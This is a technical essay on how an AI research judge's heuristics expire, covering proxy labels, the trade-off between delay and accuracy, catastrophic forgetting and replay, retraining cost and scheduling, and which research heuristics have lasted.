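Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct, because the alternative might be better. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the alternative. These models may share a bias, or the authors may have missed something, and nobody can tell which without doing the work. Authors' suggestions are available immediately, but like a mentor's answers, they may reflect outdated taste.

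### Expert judgment

Asking experts to compare proposals takes longer, but a laboratory can ask about the exact choices it faces. The TASTE benchmark consists of such comparisons. The best model scored 60% on it, and experienced researchers scored an estimated 77%. Baig and colleagues had to discard most of the ratings they collected to get 92 reliable comparisons.

Ten AI safety researchers rated 135 proposals, with four researchers rating each one. At first, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. When a researcher was strongly confident after this discussion, researchers from outside the pair agreed 68% of the time. Agreement was 59% when researchers were strongly confident before any discussion, and 49% after discussion when judgments at every confidence level were included.

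The researchers spent about 90 hours on this process, roughly an hour for each pair in the final benchmark. That is slower than automatic scoring but far quicker than waiting years for a long-run result.

Baig and colleagues also tested whether models could learn these preferences from examples in their prompts. Adding examples to the rating instructions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 48% to 54% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Models given examples often relied on crude shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

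About 17% of the researchers' disagreements arose because one of them had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, such as how well a technique would generalise. These expectations are research heuristics. If a field has shifted and everyone's experience is out of date, discussion can't update them, so experts could agree confidently and still be wrong.

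### Ratings before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether ratings of research ideas hold up after the ideas are carried out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one language-processing idea to carry out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote them up as short papers. Reviewers then rated the projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

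The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas on every measure before execution and lower on every measure afterward. The final gap could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' ratings fell significantly more than the human ideas' did. Ratings of individual ideas before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases.

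Reviewers had often assumed that a proposed method would work. Once they saw results, they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Changes to the plans explain little of the gap. In six projects, all based on AI ideas, the researchers had replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those projects didn't change the conclusions.

The link between an idea's rating and its result depended on whether a human or an AI had the idea. Effectiveness ratings held steady for human ideas but fell by 1.9 points for AI ideas, so a surrogate index learned from human ideas would have greatly overrated the AI ones. Automation can cause this failure of comparability even when the field hasn't changed, because the ideas come from a new source.

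Si and colleagues tested only ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and newer models may generate ideas that hold up better. The later ratings are still proxies, because reviewers judged short papers rather than long-run success.

### Early citations

Early citations are the slowest of the four proxies. TastyBench, a small benchmark of research taste, uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. It measures this over the first 15 months for 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

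Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 read short descriptions of the papers' ideas, without the results, and judged them in pairs. All three ranked the papers poorly, and longer descriptions of the methods didn't help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full introductions and methods sections, which often hint at the results, its ranking correlated at 0.525 with the real one.

None of these models had been trained for the task, unlike the citation judges that got more than 80% of pairs right. TastyBench was also a hard test, because every paper already had at least 20 citations, which ruled out obvious failures. Citation velocity also takes 15 months to measure, which is a long time in a fast field. If heuristics have a half-life of six months, a lesson from citation velocity has lost 82% of its advantage by the time we can measure it, even if the proxy is perfectly accurate.

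### When a noisier label is worth more

Let q be the share of cases in which a proxy agrees with the verdict that is correct today. Since guessing gets half of them right, the proxy provides a share 2q − 1 of the greatest possible advantage over guessing. With a half-life of h years, a true verdict that takes L years keeps 2^(−L/h) of its advantage. A proxy available at once is therefore worth more per label when

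2q − 1 > 2^(−L/h).

| Half-life of heuristics | Wait for the true verdict | Advantage the true verdict keeps | Accuracy the proxy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 years | 76% | 88% |
| 1 year | 2 years | 25% | 63% |
| 6 months | 2 years | 6% | 53% |
| 6 months | 5.6 months | 52% | 76% |

In the slow field in the first row, a proxy that is right 80% of the time isn't worth using if the laboratory gets the same number of true verdicts. If the field speeds up tenfold but true verdicts take as long as before, the same proxy is far better than waiting. But a proxy can be better than a late verdict and still be unreliable. In the third row, a proxy that is right 55% of the time would be better than waiting, although a judge who relied on it would barely do better than guessing.

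Proxies can also provide more labels. If their errors are random, n proxy labels with accuracy q are about as informative as n(2q − 1)² perfect ones, because the errors partly cancel out. In the first row, ten times as many labels would lower the required accuracy from 88% to 62%.

The TASTE ratings show the same trade-off between quality and quantity. If two researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, 68% agreement implies that each is right about 80% of the time, and 53% agreement implies about 62%. The 65 comparisons with 68% agreement are then equivalent to about 23 perfect labels, and the 370 unfiltered comparisons with 53% agreement to about 22. But 53% is so close to chance that the unfiltered comparisons could be uninformative.

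More labels don't correct a systematic bias. If reviewers overrate AI-generated ideas, a model trained on thousands of their ratings will learn to overrate them too.

The link can also weaken after the laboratory last checked it. If its information about the link is L years old and the proxy's advantage has a half-life of k years, the condition becomes

(2q − 1) × 2^(−L/k) > 2^(−L/h).

If k equals h, a proxy label is always less useful than a long-run outcome label, because the link between proxy and outcome expires as fast as the heuristics do. For the fast field in the third row, a proxy that was right 80% of the time when last checked is more useful per label only if k is more than about seven months.

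A laboratory needs about 80 long-run outcomes to notice that a proxy's accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70%. At 1,000 outcomes a year, it would collect them in a month, once the first had arrived. A laboratory that learned the outcomes of only five research programmes a year would need 16 years.

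## Retraining experiments: forgetting and cost

A laboratory that has collected new outcome labels still has to update its models with them. Training on the new labels alone can damage abilities a model still needs, and retraining from scratch on all the data is expensive. Experiments on language models show that engineers can prevent most of the damage by replaying some old data during training, although this can also preserve expired lessons.

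### How new training overwrites old abilities

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, such as 1 + 1 and 6 + 1. Once it had learned them, they trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. After one round of training on the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones correctly. It even got much worse at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets.

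People forget less abruptly than neural networks. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an earlier experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded fairly gradually. McCloskey and Cohen simulated this experiment with a neural network, which lost almost all of the old pairs after the amount of new training that left people with half.

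The network forgets because it stores many lessons in the same weights. Suppose a tiny model scores research proposals by adding up weights of 0.5 for cleaning data, 0.5 for photographs and 0 for text. A plan to clean a set of photographs scores 1, which means it is worth doing. The model is then trained on one new outcome, in which cleaning a text dataset was a waste of time and should have scored −1. The model had scored that plan 0.5, which is 1.5 too high. Gradient descent, the standard training method, splits the correction equally between the weights for cleaning and text, so each falls by 0.75. Cleaning is now at −0.25 and text at −0.75, and the text plan correctly scores −1. But the score for cleaning photographs has dropped from 1 to 0.25, although no outcome contradicted it.

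Nothing corrects this loss, because training reduces errors only on the data it includes. Other weights would fit both outcomes, such as 0 for cleaning, 1 for photographs and −1 for text, and alternating between the two outcomes during training leads to weights that fit both. McCloskey and Cohen's network also learned old and new pairs without trouble when it trained on both together. Replay works because it, too, includes old data in training.

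### Replay and learning rates

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues tested replay on models with up to 10 billion parameters. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from one collection of mostly English text, then on 300 billion from another.

Engineers usually shrink the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, as training goes on. A model that resumes training at the small final rate adapts poorly to new data, so Ibrahim and colleagues raised the rate again and then lowered it gradually. This helped the model learn the new text but also made it forget more of the old. The table shows the results for the largest model. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

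| Training | Loss on old text | Loss on new text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old text only | 1.75 | 2.24 | 1.99 |
| Old text, then new | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Old text, then new with 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| Both from scratch | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

Replaying 5% of old text prevented more than four fifths of the forgetting and didn't measurably hurt performance on the new text. The updated model performed nearly as well as one trained from scratch on both collections, with half as much computing.

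A bigger change in the data needs more replay. When a smaller model's training switched from English to German, its loss on English rose by 1.39, so it typically gave the correct next token a quarter of its earlier probability. With 1% replay, the rise was about half as large, and with 25% it was 0.16. DeepSeek used 30% replay when it trained its V2 model on another 6 trillion tokens to improve the model's coding. If the old data are no longer available, a model can generate text to replay instead, an approach that *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) covers.

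### Forgetting that a research judge needs

Replaying papers from 2014 during retraining would preserve a judge's ability to detect when an experiment lacks a fair comparison, but it would also preserve the outdated verdict that word2vec is the best way to represent words.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, found this problem in ordinary web text. They trained 3-billion-parameter models in sequence on 114 monthly snapshots of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024. In one version, half of each month's training text was replayed from earlier snapshots, and the peak learning rate declined from month to month. Across all the snapshots, this version did about as well as a series of seven models retrained from scratch roughly every two years. It used 440 billion training tokens, compared with 1.16 trillion for the series. Models trained without replay predicted current text slightly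 better but forgot much more of the older text.

The best amount of replay depended on the subject. The table compares models trained without replay, with half replay, and with equal shares of data from every month so far. Each number is the model's extra loss over a model trained from scratch on data up to July 2024, averaged over tests from the same period as the latest training data.

| Test text | No replay | Half replay | Equal shares |
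|---|---|---|---|
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| Documentation for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| Documentation for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Replay improved results on mathematics and on NumPy, a programming library from 1995. It worsened results on Stack Overflow and on PyTorch, a machine learning library released in 2016, where newer text was more useful. When every month's text had an equal share of the training mix, less than 1% of the text used in the final month was new.

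A laboratory could therefore always replay general text and worked reasoning to preserve skills, but replay outcome labels only from the period in which they still help more than they mislead. It would be hard to know which labels have expired. Li and colleagues suggest adding dates to training documents. A model might then learn that a choice was right in 2014 without also learning that it is right today.

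### A model trained year by year on arXiv

*Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series*, by Dong, Lyu and Ke (2025), reports the retraining experiment closest to research knowledge. They trained a small language model, AnnualBERT, on the full text of arXiv papers up to 2008. Then, for each year from 2009 to 2020, they trained it further on that year's papers alone and saved a copy.

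To see what each copy had retained, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its internal representations of 1,600 abstracts from a given year, then tested the classifier on 200 others. Later copies were worse at sorting old papers into eight broad fields, and the loss grew with the age of the papers. But they were better at sorting old papers into 172 narrow subjects, perhaps because they had seen more examples of each. Because each test used a newly trained classifier, the results show what information the copies still contained, not whether they would have used it unprompted.

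Dong and colleagues also trained a model once on all the papers in shuffled order, then had it fill in a missing word in a sentence about neural networks for images. It gave the correct answer, ResNet, a probability of 45%. Because its training mixed all the dates together, it still gave 18% to AlexNet, the older network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The yearly copies instead showed how the balance between the two changed over time.

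Another test used the 2014 copy to help predict citations between papers from 2015 to 2020. The further ahead it had to predict, the more real citations it missed, but the citations it did predict remained about as reliable. A research judge that aged this way would still be right about the directions it recommended, but would overlook more and more good new ones. However, the false citations in the test linked random papers, so they may have been easier to reject than bad research proposals, which can look much more plausible.

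Preventing a model from forgetting does little to help it with material it never learned. Holzinger and Colletti cite an earlier benchmark in which performance on an arXiv task fell by about 20% on later papers. Continual-learning methods, which are designed for training on one dataset after another, hardly narrowed the gap.

### Training that changes less of the model

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In supervised tuning, engineers give the model answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model both ways on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. The two methods produced similar gains on the new task, but scores on unrelated tests fell substantially after supervised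 tuning and stayed nearly the same after reinforcement learning.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference to how far the model's answers on the new task move away from its original ones. They measured this with the KL divergence,

KL = Σ π₀(y) × ln(π₀(y)/π(y)),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose a judge initially gives the better of two proposals a 60% chance. Raising that to 70% gives a divergence of 0.02, while raising it to 90% gives 0.31. The judge favours the same proposal either way, but the second change is about 14 times larger by this measure.

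The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the small experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct answers would move the network least. Supervised tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from staying close to the original model.

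This favours training research judges by rewarding correct picks, as Tong and colleagues did. But such training may also preserve expired heuristics, because reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model sometimes gives. If a judge gives an outdated verdict 99% of the time, it has only about an 8% chance of giving the right answer at least once in eight attempts at the same question.

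Engineers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. The best-known method, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, two matrices of width 16 contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the original's 16.8 million. Researchers are still developing variants such as KeepLoRA, one of several 2026 methods listed in *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026).

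Added weights suit lessons that expire, because removing the weights restores the original model exactly. A laboratory could train a new set on recent outcomes and delete last year's set. However, added weights can interfere with the model's other abilities while they are in use. They can counteract outdated assumptions in the original model but can't remove them.

### Loss of plasticity

Repeated retraining can also make a network worse at learning new tasks. This is called loss of plasticity, and it is different from forgetting old tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training networks on thousands of image tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and the tasks didn't get harder. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they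 did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

In a second experiment, they gave a more modern network five new classes of image at a time while continuing to train it on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but by the time it had all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower. In a third experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to relearn how to walk each time the friction of the floor changed. With a standard reinforcement-learning method, it did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

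As training continued, many of the networks' units stopped responding to almost any input, and the weights kept growing. Penalising large weights helped in many cases. Continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step, worked best. It kept the networks able to learn for as long as the experiments ran.

Dohare and colleagues didn't test large language models because a systematic study would have cost too much. Li and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring. Their models went through 113 monthly updates and, even without replay, predicted current web text about as well on average as a model trained from scratch on all the data. But neighbouring months of web text are much more alike than unrelated image tasks. If automation made AI research change abruptly every few months, a judge would need larger and more frequent changes, and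 a laboratory that kept updating the same weights would have to check that the judge was still learning. Starting each update from the original model would avoid this problem.

### What retraining costs

Teaching new verdicts to an existing model takes far less computing than updating its general knowledge. The first figure in the table is Gong and colleagues' training time. The others are estimates that assume the usual rule of about six operations per parameter per token for training, and an A100 chip that performs 125 trillion useful operations a second. The prices assume $2 an hour.

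| Kind of training | Example | A100 hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste training on an existing model | Several thousand management articles | 8 | $16 |
| Small general update | 3 billion parameters, one month of web text | 120 | $240 |
| Large general update | 10 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Full retraining | 10 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens | 80,000 | $160,000 |

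AnnualBERT has only 110 million parameters, but training its first version took 108 hours on eight A40 chips. If training time scales with the number of words, an average yearly update would have taken about five or six hours on the same chips.

Dohare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that retraining a large language model could cost millions of dollars, and the largest training runs since then have probably cost far more.

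### How often to retrain

If a laboratory retrains a model every T years, the model's age rises from zero to T between runs. Its lessons are therefore T/2 years older on average than if the laboratory retrained continuously. With a drift rate of D, about DT/2 of all verdicts have flipped since the last run. Let C be the cost of a run and v the yearly loss if every verdict had flipped. The total cost per year is

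C/T + vDT/2.

Retraining more often raises the first part and lowers the second. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, which gives

T = √(2C/(vD)).

The two parts are then equal, and the total is √(2CvD).

Suppose a judge starts with 80% accuracy, and each point it loses wastes $1 million of experiments a year. If every verdict flipped, its accuracy would fall by 60 points to 20%, so v is $60 million. The table shows the best interval and total yearly cost for runs at three prices.

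| Cost of a run | Best interval, 5% drift | Yearly cost | Best interval, 50% drift | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9 days | $77,000 | 3 days | $245,000 |
| $1 million | 10 months | $2.4 million | 3 months | $7.7 million |
| $10 million | 2.6 years | $7.7 million | 10 months | $24 million |

When drift rises tenfold, the best retraining interval shrinks by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten, and the yearly cost grows by the same factor. The laboratory accepts a somewhat staler model because it can't afford ten times as many retraining runs. But if it also runs ten times as many experiments, at the same cost each, v rises tenfold as well. The best interval then shrinks tenfold, and retraining and staleness cost the same per experiment as before.

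The formula assumes steady drift. If a field is stable for years and then changes suddenly, a fixed schedule wastes money in the stable period and may respond late to the change. Holzinger and Colletti mention research on retraining when monitoring detects drift, an approach that would suit such a field better. But monitoring research taste also depends on fresh outcomes.

Retraining more often doesn't make verdicts arrive sooner. If verdicts take L years, a retraining run takes R years, and runs are T years apart, the newest lessons are on average L + R + T/2 years old. With a two-year wait, a one-month run and a ten-month interval, that is two and a half years. Retraining every day would cut that by only five months.

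### Updating without training

A laboratory can also store past choices and their verdicts in a database, retrieve the ones most similar to a new choice, and add them to the model's prompt. The model can then use a lesson as soon as the verdict arrives. This method leaves the weights unchanged, so it causes no forgetting, and the laboratory can delete an entry once it expires.

Retrieval works best when one recent fact settles the choice. In late 2018, a note that BERT had beaten word2vec would have been enough to correct many outdated recommendations. Retrieval works less well for a tendency that appears only across hundreds of outcomes, because the model gets a few at a time and still interprets them using its old heuristics. On the TASTE benchmark, examples in the prompt helped one model and hurt another.

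Long prompts also use computing time at every decision. Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 new outcomes of 400 tokens each. Training on a token takes about three times as much computing as reading it, so one training pass through all the outcomes takes as much computing as reading 1.2 million tokens. Adding 50 outcomes to a prompt means reading 20,000 extra tokens, so 60 decisions use as much extra computing as one training pass, and 600 use as much as ten. An automated laboratory that chooses thousands of experiments between updates would save computing by training. For a handful of decisions about research programmes, putting the evidence in the prompt makes more sense.

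### Whether labels or computing is scarcer

For training taste into an existing model, fresh labels are much scarcer than computing power. Each reliable comparison in the TASTE benchmark took about an hour of expert time, so 1,000 comparisons would take about 1,000 hours, while training on them might take a few hours on one chip. A laboratory that collected 1,000 labels a year would have only about 25 new ones for each run if it retrained every nine days, and about eight if it retrained every three. It could afford the computing for such frequent runs, but would seldom have enough new labels to change the model much.

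Computing power also limits how many labels a laboratory can produce. A thousand TasteVal attempts at 40 hours each take 40,000 hours on an H100 chip, thousands of times as long as the taste training itself. Each attempt yields more than one label, but those labels are far from independent. When a label requires a large training run, even a company with ample computing power can produce only a few.

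Good judgment may require up-to-date general knowledge as well as recent verdicts. Tong and colleagues found that newer base models held up better on later papers, but their comparison couldn't show why. If newer background knowledge was the reason, taste training alone won't keep a judge current, and the laboratory will also have to pay for large updates to the underlying model. Computing could then become scarcer than labels, especially for tactical choices, where automatic scores supply plenty of labels.

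## Which research heuristics last

How much a research judge must relearn depends on which of its heuristics expire. Broad rules have usually lasted longer than specific ones, which partly supports one reply to the expiry argument, that only object-level heuristics expire. If that were so, a laboratory could keep a model's rules about how to choose and learn, and replace only its verdicts on particular methods. But some rules about how to do research have expired too, and those that last are often too general to decide between two good options.

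### Ten heuristics from researchers' advice

Many successful researchers have written down or lectured on their heuristics. In *Hamming's talk*, a summary of a lecture, the mathematician Richard Hamming advises scientists to work on important problems of the right kind, which rules out time travel and teleportation. Schulman (2020) first wrote the advice in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* for trainees at OpenAI. Sutton's main rule in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), drawn from 70 years of AI research, is that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In *Stanford CS25*, a pair of lectures from 2024, Wei and Chung apply similar ideas to language models.

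The table also includes a rule from Nanda's *My research process* and one from *You and Your Research*, a blogger's comments on Hamming's lecture.

| Heuristic | Source | Level | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on important problems of the right kind | *Hamming's talk* | Meta | None could count against it |
| Change focus every seven years | *You and Your Research* | Meta | The blogger now prefers four |
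| Start from a goal, not from an idea in a paper | Schulman | Meta | Fits his own career, otherwise untested |
| Look for solutions that also apply to other problems | Schulman | Meta | OpenAI trained chatbots with a method from his work on simulated robots |
| A 10% improvement should take two lines of code | Schulman | Meta | AI tools now write extra lines cheaply |
| Act without knowing the "correct" next step | *My research process* | Meta | Too vague to check |
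| Study what is driving the change | Wei and Chung | Meta | Too few changes to tell |
| Prefer methods that exploit more computing to built-in human knowledge | Sutton | Object, but very broad | Has held in language and vision |
| Leave bidirectional attention out of language models | Wei and Chung | Object | Most leading chatbots did so in 2025 |
| Change what models are trained to achieve | Wei and Chung | Object | OpenAI's o1 did so later in 2024 |

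Bidirectional attention lets a language model use the words both before and after a given word. In the second lecture, Hyung Won Chung, then at OpenAI, recalled that it raised scores on a hard question-answering test by perhaps 20 points in 2018. When he and his colleagues later compared models with and without it, it made little difference. It had also become a nuisance in chatbots, because it makes the model reprocess the earlier conversation at every turn. Using bidirectional attention, an object-level heuristic, thus went from very useful to slightly harmful in about six years, although Chung called his evidence highly anecdotal.

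Chung also argued that training a model to reproduce a single correct answer had become the bottleneck, and that learned rewards were a promising alternative. Later that year, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. But Chung worked at OpenAI, so he may have seen early results before he made the argument.

Sutton's rule has the best record of the ten heuristics. The encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson* describes two later studies that support it, one of 20 years of computer vision papers and one of reinforcement learning. The rule has also outlasted one of Sutton's examples. In 2019 he wrote that modern vision systems had little built in beyond convolution and a few related assumptions. A year later, transformers, which have less built in, began to match them. Sutton's rule is object-level because it is about AI methods, yet his examples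 go back to the 1970s. How long a heuristic lasts may depend more on how broad it is than on whether it is object-level.

The meta-heuristics seem durable partly because they are hard to test. Working on important problems will be good advice whichever problems turn out to be important. A number in a meta-heuristic can expire even if the rule doesn't. The blogger shortened Hamming's seven years to four because research now moves faster. Schulman meant his two lines of code only as an illustration, but the right limit depends on how much work it takes to write and maintain code, and AI has changed that.

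### Why advice is weak evidence

Most people who write research guides are successful researchers, which makes it hard to tell whether their heuristics helped. If nine in ten researchers persist with one problem for years, about nine in ten successful researchers will have done so even if persistence makes no difference.

Schulman recalls that many researchers took up a method called Q-learning after DeepMind used it to play Atari games. He had already decided it didn't suit the simulated robots he was teaching to walk, so he stayed with another approach, which led to his best-known algorithms. Researchers who stayed just as firmly with methods that never worked are rarely asked for advice, so testing Schulman's heuristic would require comparing projects that followed it with similar projects that didn't.

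A sample of famous old heuristics will also make heuristics in general look more durable than they are, because people have mostly forgotten the guides whose advice expired. They still read Hamming's lecture because much of it still seems true.

Agreement between these authors is weaker evidence than it seems, because they have read each other. Schulman recommends Hamming's lecture, Jason Wei recommends both Hamming and Schulman in *Practicing AI research*, and Chung builds his lecture on Sutton's essay. Chung also admits that such judgment often fails. He hopes that studying the causes of change might raise the accuracy of his predictions from 1% to 10%. He considers this worthwhile because one correct prediction can outweigh all the others.

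### How advice on regularisation expired

Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, tested some standard advice, including the advice to use L2 regularisation, which discourages memorisation by penalising large weights. On ImageNet, a network trained with the penalty got 76.4% of test images right, compared with 70.3% without it. The penalty made a negligible difference in small language models, where the loss was 2.975 with it and 2.980 without it.

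The penalty did little for the language models because they were not overfitting. An image classifier can go through the same photographs many times and memorise them, but a language model in pretraining has more text than it can fit, so it does about as well on new text as on the text it has seen. Two related pieces of advice also failed. Small batches of training data and the highest stable learning rate tend to help image classifiers, but the language models did best with medium-sized batches and much lower learning rates.

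The old advice to add a regulariser is still correct for ImageNet. It expired as a guide to frontier research because researchers moved on to a problem where models no longer did much better on their training data than on new data. Only researchers who had learned the advice without that condition would have to relearn it. If laboratories run short of text and repeat the same documents many times, memorisation could become a problem again, and models could again need a regulariser.

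An object-level heuristic therefore lasts longer when researchers state the condition it depends on. But they often discover that condition only when it fails. While every important model could memorise its training data, researchers would not have seen from their results that the advice depended on this ability.

Xiao's experiments also suggest that meta-heuristics can expire, not only object-level ones. Machine learning researchers used to test an idea on a small dataset and, if it worked, try it on a larger one. This is a meta-heuristic because it is about how to learn whether any method works. It has become less reliable because a method that outperforms others in small training runs can do worse than them in large ones.

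In one case, a package of changes to a language model beat the standard recipe in training runs of up to 200 to 300 exaflops (one exaflop here is a billion billion calculations) but lost to it in larger runs. Wei recommends plotting results at several scales, but even this would have misled a researcher here. When Xiao fitted curves to runs of up to 40 exaflops, the curves crossed at 4,000 to 5,000 exaflops, more than ten times too high. Better forecasts may be possible, since OpenAI reported accurate predictions for GPT-4 from runs a thousand times smaller, but Xiao notes that OpenAI's method remains unclear.

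### What a judge learns from one field

Experiments on models can separate general lessons from local ones better than advice can. Tong and colleagues trained some of their citation judges only on computer science papers, then tested them on every field. The table shows the results for Qwen3 30B. The last column divides the model's gain from training on computer science papers alone by its gain from training on papers in all fields.

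| Test papers | Before training | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4% | 82.7% | 83.5% | 92% |
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 83.3% | 89.7% | 35% |
| Physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% | 39% |
| Other fields | 63.9% | 71.2% | 77.4% | 53% |
| Overall | 69.7% | 76.4% | 82.7% | 52% |

The model trained on computer science also improved in fields it hadn't trained on, so part of what it learned was general. But its gain in those fields was only about a third to a half of the gain from training on all fields. The rest seems to come from knowledge specific to each field. The smaller training set can't easily explain the shortfall, since the model did almost as well in computer science as the one trained on all fields.

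The split varies between models. Qwen2.5 32B scored 81.8% overall after training on computer science alone and 81.5% after training on all fields, so it seems to have gained nothing from field-specific lessons. Some of the general improvement may have nothing to do with taste, because a model could score higher in every field by no longer favouring whichever paper was presented first. This probably explains most of the gain for the smallest model, whose score rose from 5.3% to 55.2%.

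In one comparison, the Qwen3 30B judge, trained on all fields, correctly chose a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data. Its stated reason was that optimisation algorithms remain useful for longer, while methods of generating data change often. This suggests a general rule of favouring durable contributions, which could work in any field. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice.

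Transfer between fields is only indirect evidence that a lesson will last. The test covers the same period in every field, so the fields share that period's fashions and publishing habits. In 2020, a rule that favoured papers about Covid-19 would probably have predicted citations in medicine, economics and computer science, then become much less useful in all three within a few years. Other lessons last even though they don't transfer. For example, a rule about which kinds of proof mathematicians value may be useless in physics but still work in mathematics for decades.

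A direct test would be to train a judge on computer science papers from before 2012 and evaluate it on later ones. Nobody appears to have checked whether the lessons that transferred to physics are also the ones that still held after deep learning. If they are, transfer could serve as a quick proxy for durability.

### Durable rules and close choices

A rule that holds in many conditions usually can't depend on the details of any of them, so it can't distinguish between options that differ only in those details. Suppose a laboratory has 16 proposals for improving a language model, and only one will work. Eight add hand-written rules of grammar, and the other eight use different methods to learn from more data. Sutton's rule eliminates the first eight but can't rank the rest, because they all follow it.

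To choose one proposal from 16, a laboratory must halve the list four times, and the durable rule guides only the first cut. The other three depend on local knowledge, such as which optimiser works best at the current scale. If the laboratory makes each of these three choices with 80% accuracy, its chance of picking the right proposal is 0.8³, or 51%. After one half-life, the accuracy of each choice falls to 65% and the chance to 27%. Once the local knowledge has fully expired, the accuracy is 50% and the chance is one in eight, still twice that of a random pick from all 16.

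Once its local knowledge expires, the laboratory therefore needs extra attempts, but the durable rule limits how many. If it tests the remaining eight in random order, it will need 4.5 attempts on average, compared with 8.5 for the full list. The extra attempts add little delay if each experiment finishes in a day. If each attempt is a research programme that takes a year, the laboratory would need several years or enough resources to run many at once.

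Meta-heuristics such as testing the riskiest assumption first can also reduce the work needed to reject each of the remaining eight proposals, although they don't show which one is best. A laboratory that knows how to design such tests can rebuild its local knowledge faster, as long as results from small tests still hold at full scale.

The example also assumes that the durable rule never eliminates the right proposal, but whether that is true depends on the deadline. Sutton concedes that built-in human knowledge always helps in the short term. Chung adds that a method with very little built-in structure may not work at all until far more computing is available. He recommends adding as much structure as current computing requires and removing it later, but judging how much is required takes the kind of local knowledge that expires.

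### Learning how to respond to change

A model might avoid some relearning if it could learn how heuristics expire. Chung advises studying the change itself by finding the main force behind it, understanding that force well, and projecting it forward. He thinks the main force in AI is cheaper computing, and estimates that the same money buys ten times as much computing every five years. At that rate, a heuristic that fails once training runs are a hundred times larger would last ten years if spending stayed constant, and less if spending grew.

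If Chung is right, this weakens the claim that automated research changes conditions sooner (premise 3). A heuristic that fails above 300 exaflops will fail when a laboratory reaches that scale, however many papers about smaller models have appeared by then. Automated research would make such heuristics expire sooner only if it led to larger training runs, for instance through cheaper chips or more investment, or to more efficient methods with the same effect as more computing.

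AI research has had few regimes, so it is hard to learn from experience whether Chung's method works. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports Sutskever's view that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with another age of research beginning in 2026. On this account, the field has changed regime about once every seven years. If a method correctly predicted the effects of 80% of these changes, we would need about 11 changes, or nearly 80 years, to distinguish it from guessing. Sutton's essay has only four main examples (chess, Go, speech and vision). He chose them knowing how they had turned out, and cheaper computing drove all four, so they count as fewer than four independent tests.

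Subfields such as word vectors, translation metrics and image recognition have also changed suddenly, and engineers could train a judge on dozens of such histories. At each date, the judge would get only the outcomes known by then and have to predict later ones. It might learn which kinds of lesson expire first and what the early signs are. But deep learning caused many of these changes, so dozens of histories might contain only a few independent examples.

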